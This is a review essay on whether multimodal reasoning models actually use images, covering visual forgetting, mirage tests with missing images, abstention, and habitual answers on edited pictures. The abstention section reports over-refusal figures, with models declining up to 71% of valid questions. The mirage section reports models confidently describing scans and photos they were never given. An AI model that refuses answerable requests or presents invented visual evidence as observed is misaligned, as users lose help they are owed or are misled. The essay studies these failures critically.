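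Steering may change more than the length of the reasoning. Hard questions probably produce more of the long traces, and if so, the steering direction also encodes difficulty or doubt. Because a model computes its attention from its internal states, steering could also shift attention directly rather than through the longer text.

Comparing different models doesn't show whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy either. Among the six 7-billion-parameter models in one test, the two with the longest traces on perception questions (163 and 188 tokens on average) had the lowest accuracy (55.7% and 59.2%), while the two with the shortest (90 and 110 tokens) had the highest (62.3% and 63.3%). But the two models with the longest traces were also the only ones trained to imitate written traces before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues think such imitation makes the reasoning rigid, which could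 lower accuracy regardless of length.

### Accuracy over the course of a trace

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues suspect that prolonged reasoning causes a model to disregard the image, a problem they call "visual forgetting". They tested three reasoning-trained models, R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, by cutting their reasoning traces at punctuation marks and line breaks and forcing an answer from each partial trace. Accuracy rose early in the trace and then leveled off or declined. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2 points below its peak, which erased most of the gain from reasoning.

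GPT-5 classified Vision-R1's wrong answers by their main error. It attributed 55.23% to perception, such as misreading a chart, and 33.05% to logic. The researchers called an error recoverable if the model answered correctly when its reasoning was cut off at any earlier point, and they report that 32.35% of the perception errors were recoverable. They also write that most perception errors were recoverable, which would be true only if 32.35% were a share of all errors, making 59% of perception errors recoverable (32.35/55.23).

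With either denominator, the measure is loose. A model that switches between four options will sometimes pick the right one by luck. If it guessed at random at each of four cuts, it would be right at least once 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). Tian and colleagues acknowledge this and also give results for fixed cuts. Stopping early recovered 4.5% of errors at 20% of the trace, 5.1% at 40%, 8.8% at 60% and 7.6% at 80%. These figures still don't count the correct answers that stopping early would make wrong. The low figure at 20% suggests that few of the errors began with a correct answer that the model then reasoned away.

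In one randomly chosen math problem, the image's share of Vision-R1's attention fell to almost nothing within about 250 tokens. This is thin evidence because it comes from a single trace and doesn't correct for dilution, the drop in the image's share expected simply because the text grows longer.

A test that doesn't involve attention is more convincing. GPT-5 wrote 20 short claims about each image, half of them false, without seeing the question. One true claim about a geometry figure was "Point C is at the bottom-right of the triangle." The researchers cut a model's reasoning off at various points, added a claim and made the model judge it with "yes" or "no". Qwen2.5-VL-7B was less accurate the later the cut came, falling to near 50%, which is chance. If the model could still use the image fully, it should have judged such simple claims correctly. However, a model that says "yes" to everything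 also scores 50%, so the late interruption may instead have confused it about the task.

### Showing the image again

If a model uses the image less as its reasoning grows longer, reminding it of the image should help. Tian and colleagues tested two kinds of reminder. For image replay, they inserted a lower-resolution copy of the image at four roughly evenly spaced points in the reasoning trace. For the look-back prompt, they inserted a sentence such as "I have to look back" into the model's own text at about the same points. The table gives accuracy on four of their ten benchmarks.

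| Model and benchmark | Ordinary reasoning | Look-back prompt | Image replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker, MathVerse | 48.2 | 48.8 | 49.8 |
| VLAA-Thinker, MathVista | 68.0 | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| VLAA-Thinker, MMStar | 49.7 | 51.1 | 52.9 |
| VLAA-Thinker, HallusionBench | 54.7 | 55.2 | 56.2 |
| Vision-R1, MathVerse | 52.4 | 52.8 | 53.4 |
| Vision-R1, MathVista | 73.5 | 73.8 | 75.2 |
| Vision-R1, MMStar | 61.4 | 61.8 | 62.1 |
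| Vision-R1, HallusionBench | 49.5 | 50.5 | 51.8 |

Replay raised scores by about 1.5 points overall compared with ordinary reasoning. VLAA-Thinker's average over all ten benchmarks rose from 51.7% to 53.2% with replay and to 52.3% with the look-back prompt.

Both reminders sharply increased attention to the image. With replay, this is partly automatic because it adds new visual tokens to the sequence. The gain in accuracy is better evidence because it followed an intervention. But the experiment had no control, such as an unrelated picture or a neutral remark, to test whether any interruption helps by making the model reconsider. The look-back prompt adds no visual information and achieved less than half of replay's gain for VLAA-Thinker. This suggests that showing the picture again also helps.

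### Training with claims about the image

Reminders make every answer slower, so Tian and colleagues also built the claim test into training. Their method, vision-anchored policy optimization (VAPO), extends GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to a question (here five) and learns from how each response's reward compares with the group's average. VAPO also cuts each response at 20 random points and tests the model on one claim at each. A correct judgment scores sₖ = 1 and a wrong one 0. The perception reward is a weighted average:

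R_perc = Σₖ wₖsₖ / Σₖ wₖ, with wₖ = exp(1.5·aₖ/T)

Here aₖ is the position of cut k and T is the length of the trace, so a claim at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The full reward is

R = R_accuracy + R_format + 0.1·R_perc

The model receives the last term only when its final answer is right. Without this condition, it could earn the perception reward by writing trivially short reasoning.

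Trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same data, plain GRPO averaged 51.5% on the ten benchmarks and VAPO averaged 55.9%. VAPO's traces were about as long as Vision-R1's, but accuracy kept rising to the end instead of declining. Extra data alone didn't account for the improvement. In a smaller experiment, adding the claims to GRPO as ordinary training questions raised its average from 49.0% to 49.3%, while VAPO reached 51.0% with the same claims.

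Whether VAPO works by preventing forgetting is less clear. Tian and colleagues describe it as particularly effective on vision-intensive tasks, but they base this on a comparison with Vision-R1, which was trained differently. VAPO beat GRPO by an average of 5.0 points on the six math and logic benchmarks and 3.5 on the four general ones. The position of the claims also mattered little. In another small experiment, claims placed only in the first 60% of the trace raised the average from 49.0% to 51.8%, and claims placed only in the last 60% raised it to 52.4%. Practice in checking the image seems to help anywhere in the trace, so better perception in general may explain much of the gain.

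### Rechecking the image and rechecking the logic

The text of a trace also gives some indication of when a model returns to the image. Jin and colleagues divided traces into ten segments of equal length and used GPT-4.1 to look in each for visual reflection, which means reconsidering what the image shows ("Let me double-check the image"), and verbal reflection, which means reconsidering the reasoning ("Wait, my earlier assumption might be wrong"). Traces from reasoning-trained models such as QVQ-72B-Preview contained more of both than those from instruction-tuned models. Verbal reflection peaked around the middle of the trace, while visual reflection declined throughout.

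The researchers call this pattern "Look Light, Think Heavy", but they told GPT-4.1 to count plain descriptions, such as "There seems to be a red circle next to the box", as visual reflection too. A model that sensibly describes the picture first and reasons afterwards would show the same decline. The finding would be stronger if the count included only remarks that question an earlier reading of the image.

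When the researchers covered the decisive part of an image with a mosaic, models made more remarks of both kinds, so they did react to the missing evidence, but they seldom declined to answer. In attention maps for Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, weight shifts from the visual tokens to the reasoning tokens as the trace grows, though dilution would also produce this shift.

### Attention to the wrong part of the image

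A model can give plenty of attention to an image and still miss the part that matters. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, argue that step-by-step prompts scatter attention away from the relevant region. They measured this with the ratio

Γ = (average weight on the relevant visual tokens) / (average weight on all visual tokens)

A ratio of 1 means the relevant region gets the same attention as an average part of the image. The attention diverted to accumulated text cancels out of the ratio, so it can't lower it.

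The experiment used 1,450 questions from TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in photographs that includes boxes around the relevant regions. Across seven models, Γ was lower with a reasoning prompt than with a direct prompt, and highest with a prompt that guided the model towards the relevant region. Accuracy was also lower with the reasoning prompt than with the direct one, and correct answers had higher Γ than wrong ones.

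Peng and colleagues describe attention as drifting during multi-step reasoning, but they took these measurements at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The results therefore show an effect of the prompt, not of a long trace. That effect may not be harmful, because a model about to write "To answer this question" can attend to the relevant region later, while a model prompted for a direct answer must attend to it at that token.

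The two groups also disagree about what goes wrong. Peng and colleagues found that in most failures on TextVQA, the trace described the picture largely correctly but included irrelevant details. Tian and colleagues attributed most of Vision-R1's errors to misreading the image. The tasks and models differ, so both may be right. But if a model reads the image correctly and then uses the wrong detail, showing it the whole picture again may not help it select the right one.

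### Speculation and errors that carry over

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) doubt that declining attention to the image is the distinctive problem in these models, because researchers had long observed it in multimodal models that don't write out their reasoning. They blame the hallucinations on "divergent thinking", steps in which the model follows associations beyond what the image shows. GPT-5 labeled the steps in traces from R1-Onevision-7B as normal or divergent, and three graduate-level annotators checked the labels. Divergent steps contained hallucinations about five times as often as normal ones.

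Part of this difference probably comes from how divergent steps are defined. A step that departs from the visible scene is, almost by definition, more likely to mention things that aren't there. The result suggests where to look for errors, but it doesn't show why the model starts speculating.

To detect such steps automatically, Ma and colleagues convert each visual token's final internal state into a probability distribution over words. If pᵢ(y) is the probability that visual token i gives to word y, and m is the number of visual tokens, their "visual entropy" is

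E(y) = −Σᵢ pᵢ(y) log pᵢ(y) / log m

When E is above a threshold, the method multiplies the probability of each candidate next word by exp(−αE), which makes high-entropy words less likely. On a benchmark of image descriptions, this reduced a measure of how often GRIT-3B's responses mentioned absent objects from 23.8 to 16.0. It also raised accuracy from 78.1% to 81.0% on one set of yes/no questions about which objects are present. However, E is an imperfect measure of visual support. As written, the formula gives a value near zero to a word that no visual token supports, so the method doesn't penalize that word.

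A hallucination in the reasoning can also carry over into the answer. Ma and colleagues found a correlation above 0.96 between the hallucination rates of the reasoning and the answer. Of the attention the model gave to the image and the reasoning while writing the answer, less than 4% went to the image. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the outputs of two reasoning-trained models by whether the reasoning contained a hallucination. When it did, most of the answers also contained one, and when it didn't, the answers almost never did.

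Fang and colleagues call this a causal analysis, but sorting outputs can't separate the effect of the reasoning trace from the difficulty of the image. An easy image is likely to produce both a correct trace and a correct answer. Zhang's experiment, which swaps the image while keeping the rationale fixed, is better evidence that errors in the trace carry over to the answer.

Fang and colleagues also trained models on their own traces after removing the 10% of tokens that a scoring model rated least important. They report that this alone noticeably reduced hallucination. Reduced dilution is unlikely to explain the improvement, since shortening a trace by a tenth would barely change the image's share of attention. Removing filler may instead have made the visual details in the trace easier for the model to use.

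### Attention weights and actual use

Attention weights don't prove that a model uses the image. A head can give a token a large weight and get little useful information from it, and information from the image can reach the answer through text tokens that absorbed it earlier. *ThinkWise* (2026) cites consistent correlations between attention-based features and grounding, but cautions that attention does not directly measure whether the model perceived the image correctly. Experiments that change the attention give better evidence of whether the model uses the image than the weights alone.

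Peng and colleagues blocked selected attention heads from the image, choosing those that gave it a lot of attention and concentrated that attention on a small area. On TextVQA, this reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 86.88% to 40.52%, while blocking the same number of random heads left it at 86.95%. The model needs the visual information that passes through the selected heads. But blocking that information completely can't show that the milder scattering of attention under a reasoning prompt causes the usual errors.

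They came closer to testing that by increasing the selected heads' attention to regions that seemed relevant to the question. Accuracy rose in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by 2 points or less. The largest gain was 7.3 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HaloQuest, a hallucination benchmark. Qwen3-VL-30B lost 1.2 points on the same benchmark, and Qwen2-VL-7B lost 1.3 on MMStar. When Pan and colleagues shifted attention in a similar way, they also corrected more answers than they made wrong. These results are evidence that where a model attends affects its accuracy, though usually only modestly.

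Increasing total attention seems to do much less. Tian and colleagues trained a version of VAPO that rewarded attention to the visual tokens instead of correct judgments about the claims. It averaged 51.8% on six benchmarks, against 51.6% for plain GRPO and 56.0% for the original VAPO. Sinha and colleagues had somewhat more success with their attention penalty. In all five models that Peng and colleagues analyzed, more attention to the image went with attention spread more widely across it. This may explain the weak result for Tian and colleagues' version, since rewarding total attention may mostly increase attention to parts of the image that don't matter.

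## Tests that remove or blank the image

Removing the image and asking the same question again is a more direct test than measuring attention. If the model gives the same answer, it didn't need the image to reach it. It may still have used the image when it had one, because a picture can confirm an answer the wording already suggests.

Researchers use these tests to measure four different things:

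- **Blind accuracy** is the share of questions the model answers correctly without the image.
- **Accuracy lost** is accuracy with the image minus blind accuracy.
- **Abstention** is how often the model declines to answer, or picks an option such as "cannot determine", when the image can't settle the question.
- **Fabrication** is how often the model describes things that aren't there.

If a model describes an X-ray it was not given and then guesses the right diagnosis, the same response counts as a fabrication and a failure to abstain, and also raises the model's accuracy without images.

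### Scores without images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from six benchmarks, three of them medical, without the images or video frames. They divided each model's accuracy without the visuals by its accuracy with them to get a "mirage score", and they report that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average.

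This ratio overstates the problem because it includes correct answers that were lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that gets 75% right with the scans would have a mirage score of 67% if it guessed at random without them.

The scores also look lower in the counts that the researchers give for three of the models. The percentages below follow from those counts.

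| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 71 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 75 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63 |
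| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 73 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55 |

These nine scores average 63%. Asadi and colleagues also write that blind accuracy exceeded the gain from adding images in every case, but this isn't true of Gemini-3-Pro on the first two benchmarks. The counts may come from separate runs. Even so, guessing would give only 20% on the first two benchmarks and 25% on MMMU-Pro, so all three models can answer many of these questions from the text.

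The prompts required the models to select exactly one answer, so these scores can't show whether a model would have detected the missing image if allowed to decline. Most of the prompts also named the dataset. In a separate test, naming the dataset raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images, probably because the model had learned patterns in public benchmarks. All the models ran in thinking mode, so there is no comparison with direct answering.

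Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions. Lucky guesses account for some of the removals, since three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). On these 240, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance. This would be expected if GPT-5.1 often gives the same answer with the image as without it, because the set contains only questions it got wrong without the image. The remaining questions are probably also harder than average.

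### Silent omission and an explicit request to guess

In the tests above, the models were not told that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of 30 subjects, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 2.

The researchers infer that a model picks up hidden patterns when it assumes an image is present that it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess in order to find questions that don't need the image, and this check may miss some of them. The researchers' explanation is less certain, because the guessing prompt also asked the model to write its reason for the answer, which could have lowered accuracy by itself.

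Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a text-only model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the public training set of ReXVQA, with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier multimodal models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

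This result is damning for the benchmark, but it is weaker evidence about the frontier models because the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. Still, the small model's explanations can't have been based on an X-ray, so a convincing description of a scan is poor evidence that a model used the scan.

### Descriptions of missing images

To measure fabrication, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 open-ended questions that presuppose an image, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to models without images. GPT-5 judged the responses, counting one as a mirage if it expressed no uncertainty and didn't mention the missing image. The average mirage rate was over 60% for all the current frontier models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

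When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each gave anatomical details that fit its answer. Gemini-3-Pro gave an exact count of 98 people for a missing photograph of a crowd.

Adding an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data" raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. This instruction implies that visual evidence exists, so the user is partly misleading the model. The models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces, but adding a line stating that there was one attachment undid this.

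In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for internal signs that a model is giving a mirage-like answer even when it has the image. They tested each question again without the image and labeled the original response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if it expressed uncertainty or declined to answer. They then trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict the label from the model's internal states. To keep the probes from learning the topic, they paraphrased each question and paired versions that had the same image but opposite labels.

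On VQA-RAD, a linear probe was 75% accurate for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the wording reached 62% and 59% on the same two models. The gap was smaller on the other benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, for instance, the probe reached 58% for Qwen3-VL-32B and the wording-only classifier reached 55%.

Another probe used the difference between the internal states with and without the image, and it reached 96–97% on VQA-RAD. It may have detected little more than how similar the two responses were, because the label depends on that similarity and the states come partly from the responses' tokens.

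Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two kinds. In some cases the model answers from the text, and in others it forms a false image internally. They measure how much the question text helps with

PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis2.5-2B, this averages 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so if the logarithms are natural, the question typically makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD the average is −0.41, so the question makes the correct answer less probable. Yet the models gave many mirage-like responses there, and GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the questions that drew them needed the image. The researchers take this as a sign of false internal images. A simpler explanation is that the model guesses yes or no. The researchers present the two kinds as a hypothesis, and they didn't test whether changing the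 internal states would change the answers.

### Reasoning and the option to decline

Kancheti and colleagues compared direct answering with reasoning. They replaced the images in their 13 spatial benchmarks with plain gray ones. They first kept the original answer options, then added "Cannot determine from the image" as the correct answer. The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the eight reasoning-trained models built on it. Random guessing would score 38.83% with the original options.

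| Model | Accuracy with gray image | Accuracy lost | Chose "cannot determine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | 38.59 | 24.09 | 76.41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning | 37.45 | 22.23 | 43.40 |
| VL-Rethinker | 41.26 | 19.73 | 47.73 |
| ThinkLite | 42.48 | 20.13 | 36.00 |
| ViGoRL | 43.18 | 17.50 | 30.95 |
| Vision-G1 | 44.46 | 18.80 | 25.28 |
| TreeVGR | 41.91 | 19.20 | 11.35 |
| R1-Onevision | 28.10 | 18.78 | 11.22 |
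| Vision-R1 | 41.15 | 17.71 | 7.29 |
| GThinker | 44.17 | 18.35 | 5.55 |

With the reasoning prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked "cannot determine" much less often. The rate also fell for LLaVA-v1.6, by 52.8 points from 85.5%, and for InternVL3-8B, by 17.5 points from 68.1%. In one example, ViGoRL is asked where a cave is relative to some trees. Its response describes a cave entrance at the bottom of the gray image, gives coordinates for it, and answers "below".

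But the base model's blind accuracy is about equal to chance with either prompt, so reasoning did not make it better at guessing from the text. Kancheti and colleagues attribute the invented details to textual priors. That may well be right, but the priors did not lead the model to the correct option more often than chance. For the base model, the harm from reasoning was that it declined fewer questions.

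Without the images, seven of the eight trained models beat chance by 2 to 6 points. If Vision-G1 guessed at random whenever it couldn't answer a question, it could answer about 9% of all questions from the wording alone and 40% with the images. So it exploits the wording somewhat, but it needs the images for most of the questions it can answer.

A model that always picked "cannot determine" would score 100% in this comparison. The results would be stronger if the researchers had also offered that option with the real images and reported how often each model chose it. LLaVA-v1.6 did no better than guessing on these benchmarks even with the images, so its high rate with the direct prompt may partly reflect a tendency to pick that option in general. Using a gray image can also make the results misleading, because the model may not treat it as a missing image.

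### When short answers make it worse

Asking a model for a direct answer can also make it more likely to accept a blank or wrong image as evidence. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on questions paired with such images. They counted a response as a mirage if it treated the image as valid evidence for the question. Mirage rates ranged from 45% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 88% for Idefics3-8B. On a smaller set of questions, an instruction to answer directly raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 44.7% to 89.9%.

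This seems to contradict Kancheti and colleagues, who found that the same model declined more often with a direct prompt. The test format probably explains the difference. Their test listed "Cannot determine" as an option, so a model could decline in a few words, and their direct prompt didn't forbid an explanation. Without such an option, a model told to give only the answer has no obvious way to object to the image.

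A model can easily get a low mirage rate by declining too many questions. Ahmed and colleagues check for this by measuring how often a model declines when it has the right image, which the gray-image test does not measure. Telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when appropriate cut its mirage rate to 7.0%, but the model also declined 38.0% of the valid questions. Making it first classify whether the image supported the question cut the rate to 0.8%, but it then declined 71.4% of the valid questions.

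Their absolute figures are probably too high. When people checked a sample, they confirmed only about 60% of the responses that the automatic judge had called mirages.

Written reasoning can help a model decline if the model has been trained to use it that way. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse image edits that can't be done. It refused 93.0% of them when its training examples explained why the edit was impossible, and 80.1% when they contained only generic refusals. The gap was largest for mazes (96.0% against 41.3%), where the model must tell from the picture whether the edit is possible. With the explanations, it also wrongly refused fewer possible edits (0.8% against 1.5%). These results come from a single training run on a different task, but they suggest that reasoning doesn't have to make models less willing to decline.

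Newer models also have trouble judging whether they need the missing input. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In one task, models had to name a film's genres from either its plot summary or its poster, and predict the answer they would give with both. In the median test, supplying the missing input changed 70.1% of the answers, while the median predicted rate of change was below 10% on every task. A single added genre counts as a change, so the 70.1% figure overstates how much the missing input mattered in many cases.

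The models rarely said that their evidence was insufficient, but they were often right when they did. The main experiment ran them with thinking turned off. Rerunning two of them with thinking turned on gave similar results, so extra reasoning did not fix the problem in those two models.

### Does losing more accuracy mean using the image more?

Wu and colleagues studied medical images and reached a conclusion that seems more favorable to reasoning. They blurred the images in OmniMedVQA, one of their five benchmarks, by increasing amounts. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B fell sharply with reasoning and more gradually with direct answering. Accuracy also fell more with reasoning when the researchers removed the images or replaced them with black ones.

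Wu and colleagues interpret this as a stronger dependence on the image. They call the better blind scores of direct answering "pseudo-robustness", meaning that the model seems to handle bad images but is answering from language priors. Their explanation of the blind scores is convincing, because a model that still does well with a black image can't be getting its answers from the scan.

The first half doesn't follow, because accuracy can fall for reasons other than a loss of visual evidence. Suppose a model scores 75% on four-option questions with images, whether it's prompted to answer directly or to reason step by step. Without the images, the direct prompt scores 55%, because the model answers 40% of the questions correctly from their wording and guesses the rest. The reasoning prompt scores 25%, because the model invents a finding for every question and uses it to pick an essentially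 random option. Removing the images therefore lowers accuracy by 50 points with reasoning and 20 without it, although the model never declined to answer and the test hasn't shown that reasoning helped it use the real images any better.

Accuracy would also fall if reasoning led the model to decline to answer because the image was missing, which is good behavior but counts as wrong. The direct prompt in this study required a single word or phrase, which makes declining harder. One would have to count the refusals and read the reasoning traces to tell whether the model declined to answer or invented image details.

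The findings of Wu and colleagues and Kancheti and colleagues don't conflict, because a model that invents details can lose more accuracy and also fail to abstain. The two studies differ on accuracy lost, since on the spatial questions Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost slightly less with reasoning (22.2 points) than without (24.1). This is probably because the questions differ. Without the image, the base model was already at chance on the spatial questions when it answered directly, so it had no successful shortcut for reasoning to disrupt. Medical questions are often predictable from their wording, as the high blind scores found by Asadi and colleagues suggest.

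The earlier study of 3D block objects supports this explanation. It compared thinking with non-thinking for three open models, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, with the images removed. The table gives the average accuracy in each case.

| Task | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Total blocks, correct option always third | 80.9 | 55.3 |
| Number of visible floors | 43.0 | 32.0 |
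| Is a column taller than a given height? | 41.0 | 51.4 |
| Number of distinct colors | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Exact number of blocks of each color | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Thinking stopped the models from giving the same answer to every question in a task. Accuracy fell by 25.7 points where always choosing the third option had scored well, and by 11 points where "3" had been the most common answer. Accuracy rose only to about chance level on the column question, where two of the three models had always given the less common answer.

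Neither condition included an image, so greater dependence on images can't explain the large drops. Instead, thinking disrupted a shortcut, and the same could have happened with the black medical images.

### Hidden regions and wrong images

Removing the whole image is a crude test, because users are more likely to send a picture that is cropped or obscured, or to attach the wrong file. In the mosaic test by Jin and colleagues, models voiced more doubts but seldom declined to answer, so noticing a problem and declining to answer are evidently separate skills. A mosaic may also be harder to handle than a blank image, since the rest of the picture still matches the question and gives the model something to reason about.

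Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline when the image was blank or didn't match the question. Averaged over four training runs, its mirage rate on blank images fell from 73.9% to 0.4%. With a wrong image from the same field, such as another patient's chest X-ray, the rate fell only from 37.5% to 24.4%. Refusals on valid images rose from 2.6% to 14.8%. A model can learn to recognize a blank image without looking at any detail, so passing a blank-image test is weak evidence that it would notice the wrong X-ray.

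## When the model sees the evidence and answers from habit

A model can also go wrong when the picture is clear and matches the question. In one example, a realistic image of a pig has a fifth leg edited in. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B draws five boxes when told to draw a box around every leg, so it can detect the extra one. But when asked how many legs the animal has, it answers 4, the usual number for a pig.

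The edited pig and the original form a counterfactual image pair, and the model gives the same answer to both.

### Extra legs and familiar counts

The pig comes from a set of images that Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built for *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They used an image generator to draw 91 animals and add one leg to each, then checked the results by hand. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and patterned grids, and included optical illusions. The five models in the main test, including Gemini-2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about the unedited subjects.

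On the animals with an extra leg, the models were right 2.12% of the time and gave the usual number of legs 94% of the time. People who saw the picture for two seconds got 94% right. The models averaged 17.05% over all seven tasks, but this includes yes/no questions about the illusions, where guessing is right half the time. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%.

Asking the models to check again barely helped. The follow-up "Please double-check your answer" raised the overall average by 2.70 points, and an instruction to rely only on what is visible raised it by 1.87. On the animals, a prompt to locate each leg and then count the legs one by one added 0.67 points.

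Vo and colleagues tested a stronger hint. They showed o4-mini labeled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number of legs fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, because the model mostly replaced the usual number with another wrong one. So a fall in habitual answers is not enough to show that a model has started to use the picture.

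To test whether the extra leg is lost before it reaches the language model, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the image encoder's output in a small LLaVA model. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy, while the full model scored 50% and almost always answered "4". This suggests that the encoder's output contains information about the extra leg. However, the five-legged images had been edited an extra time, and the classifier may have detected traces of that editing. The full model also scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five, where there was no familiar count to default to, so some of its trouble is with counting itself.

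### Boxes, descriptions and the use rate

In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues test the three stages of a correct answer (seeing, thinking and using) without access to the model's weights.

A localization probe tests seeing. The model has to draw a separate box around every instance of the object in question, and for counting questions the boxes pass if their number equals the true count. A model could recall "four legs" from memory, but it has to put each box somewhere in the image. (The check covers only the number of boxes, so a misplaced box can still pass.)

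A text-replacement probe tests the model's reasoning by asking the same question with a written description in place of the image. For the pig, the description names the animal, says the picture was edited, and gives the number of legs. Qwen3-VL-8B answered all of these questions correctly. The test is very easy because the text contains the answer, but it shows that the model will report an unusual count.

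To measure use, Ding and colleagues compare the two images of a pair:

use rate = P( C(v, q) ≠ C(v′, q) | A(v, q) ≁ A(v′, q) )

Here v is the edited image, v′ the original and q the question. C is the model's final answer, A is its set of boxes, and ≁ means that the boxes differ in number. The use rate is the probability that the answer changes, given that the model's own box count changed. The pig example lowers the use rate because the boxes go from four to five and the answer stays at 4. A language prior that depends only on the question's wording can't change the answer. The measure needs no answer key.

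A changed answer may still not match the boxes, though, and the boxes themselves may be wrong. Counting only pairs with correct boxes on both images lowers Qwen's use rate on the edited images from 10.9% to 6.3%.

In the most common kind of failure, both the boxes and the answer were wrong. With a low image budget (at most 256 visual tokens), Qwen drew the wrong number of boxes and then answered wrongly on 69.3% of the 332 questions about edited pictures. On another 26.5%, the boxes were right but the answer was still wrong, as with the pig. By these percentages, Qwen answered correctly in only about 7 of 95 cases where the boxes were right, so better perception alone would not be enough.

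### What reasoning and more visual tokens change

Ding and colleagues then either had the model reason step by step or raised its image budget to between 1,024 and 2,560 visual tokens. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy.

| Test | Direct, low budget | Reasoning, low budget | Direct, high budget | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse (geometry) | 54.1 | 72.5 | 56.2 | 75.0 |
| DynaMath (mathematics) | 39.8 | 70.6 | 42.2 | 71.8 |
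| V* (small objects) | 59.2 | 58.1 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| BEAF subset (is an object present?) | 84.1 | 79.7 | 86.5 | 81.6 |
| Edited familiar images | 4.2 | 9.6 | 8.1 | 10.8 |

"Reasoning" here means a vote over five sampled responses, while the direct answer is a single response, so some of the gain in the reasoning columns may come from voting. The math gains are probably too large for voting to be the main cause, and they fit the pattern in earlier comparisons of the two prompts. On V*, where the model has to find a small object in a large picture, reasoning changes the score by two questions out of 191. More visual tokens help there because the low token budget loses the detail.

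BEAF consists of photographs and copies with one object edited out. Most of the answers that reasoning changed from right to wrong concerned the removed object. In its reasoning traces, the model describes the object as present and justifies this from the rest of the scene. For example, it infers a horse from a mounted police officer. Qwen's use rate on the BEAF pairs also fell, from 92.2% to 85.9%. The other main model, InternVL3.5-8B, showed no such loss, so reasoning doesn't always cause one.

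Reasoning more than doubled Qwen's correct answers on the edited familiar images, but only from about 14 to 32. The use rate rose from 10.9% to 13.6%, a difference of at most nine pairs. Step-by-step prompting therefore does very little when the model sees the evidence but answers from habit.

Newer models have the same problem in a milder form. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of normal and edited pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. With four answer options, the models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, and about three quarters of their errors on the edited pictures came from giving the usual count. Turning on thinking in four open models raised accuracy on the edited pictures by 3.8 points on average. Warning all 16 models that some images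 were digitally altered raised it by 4.3 points. Both changes helped, but the models remained far below people, who scored 97.5%.

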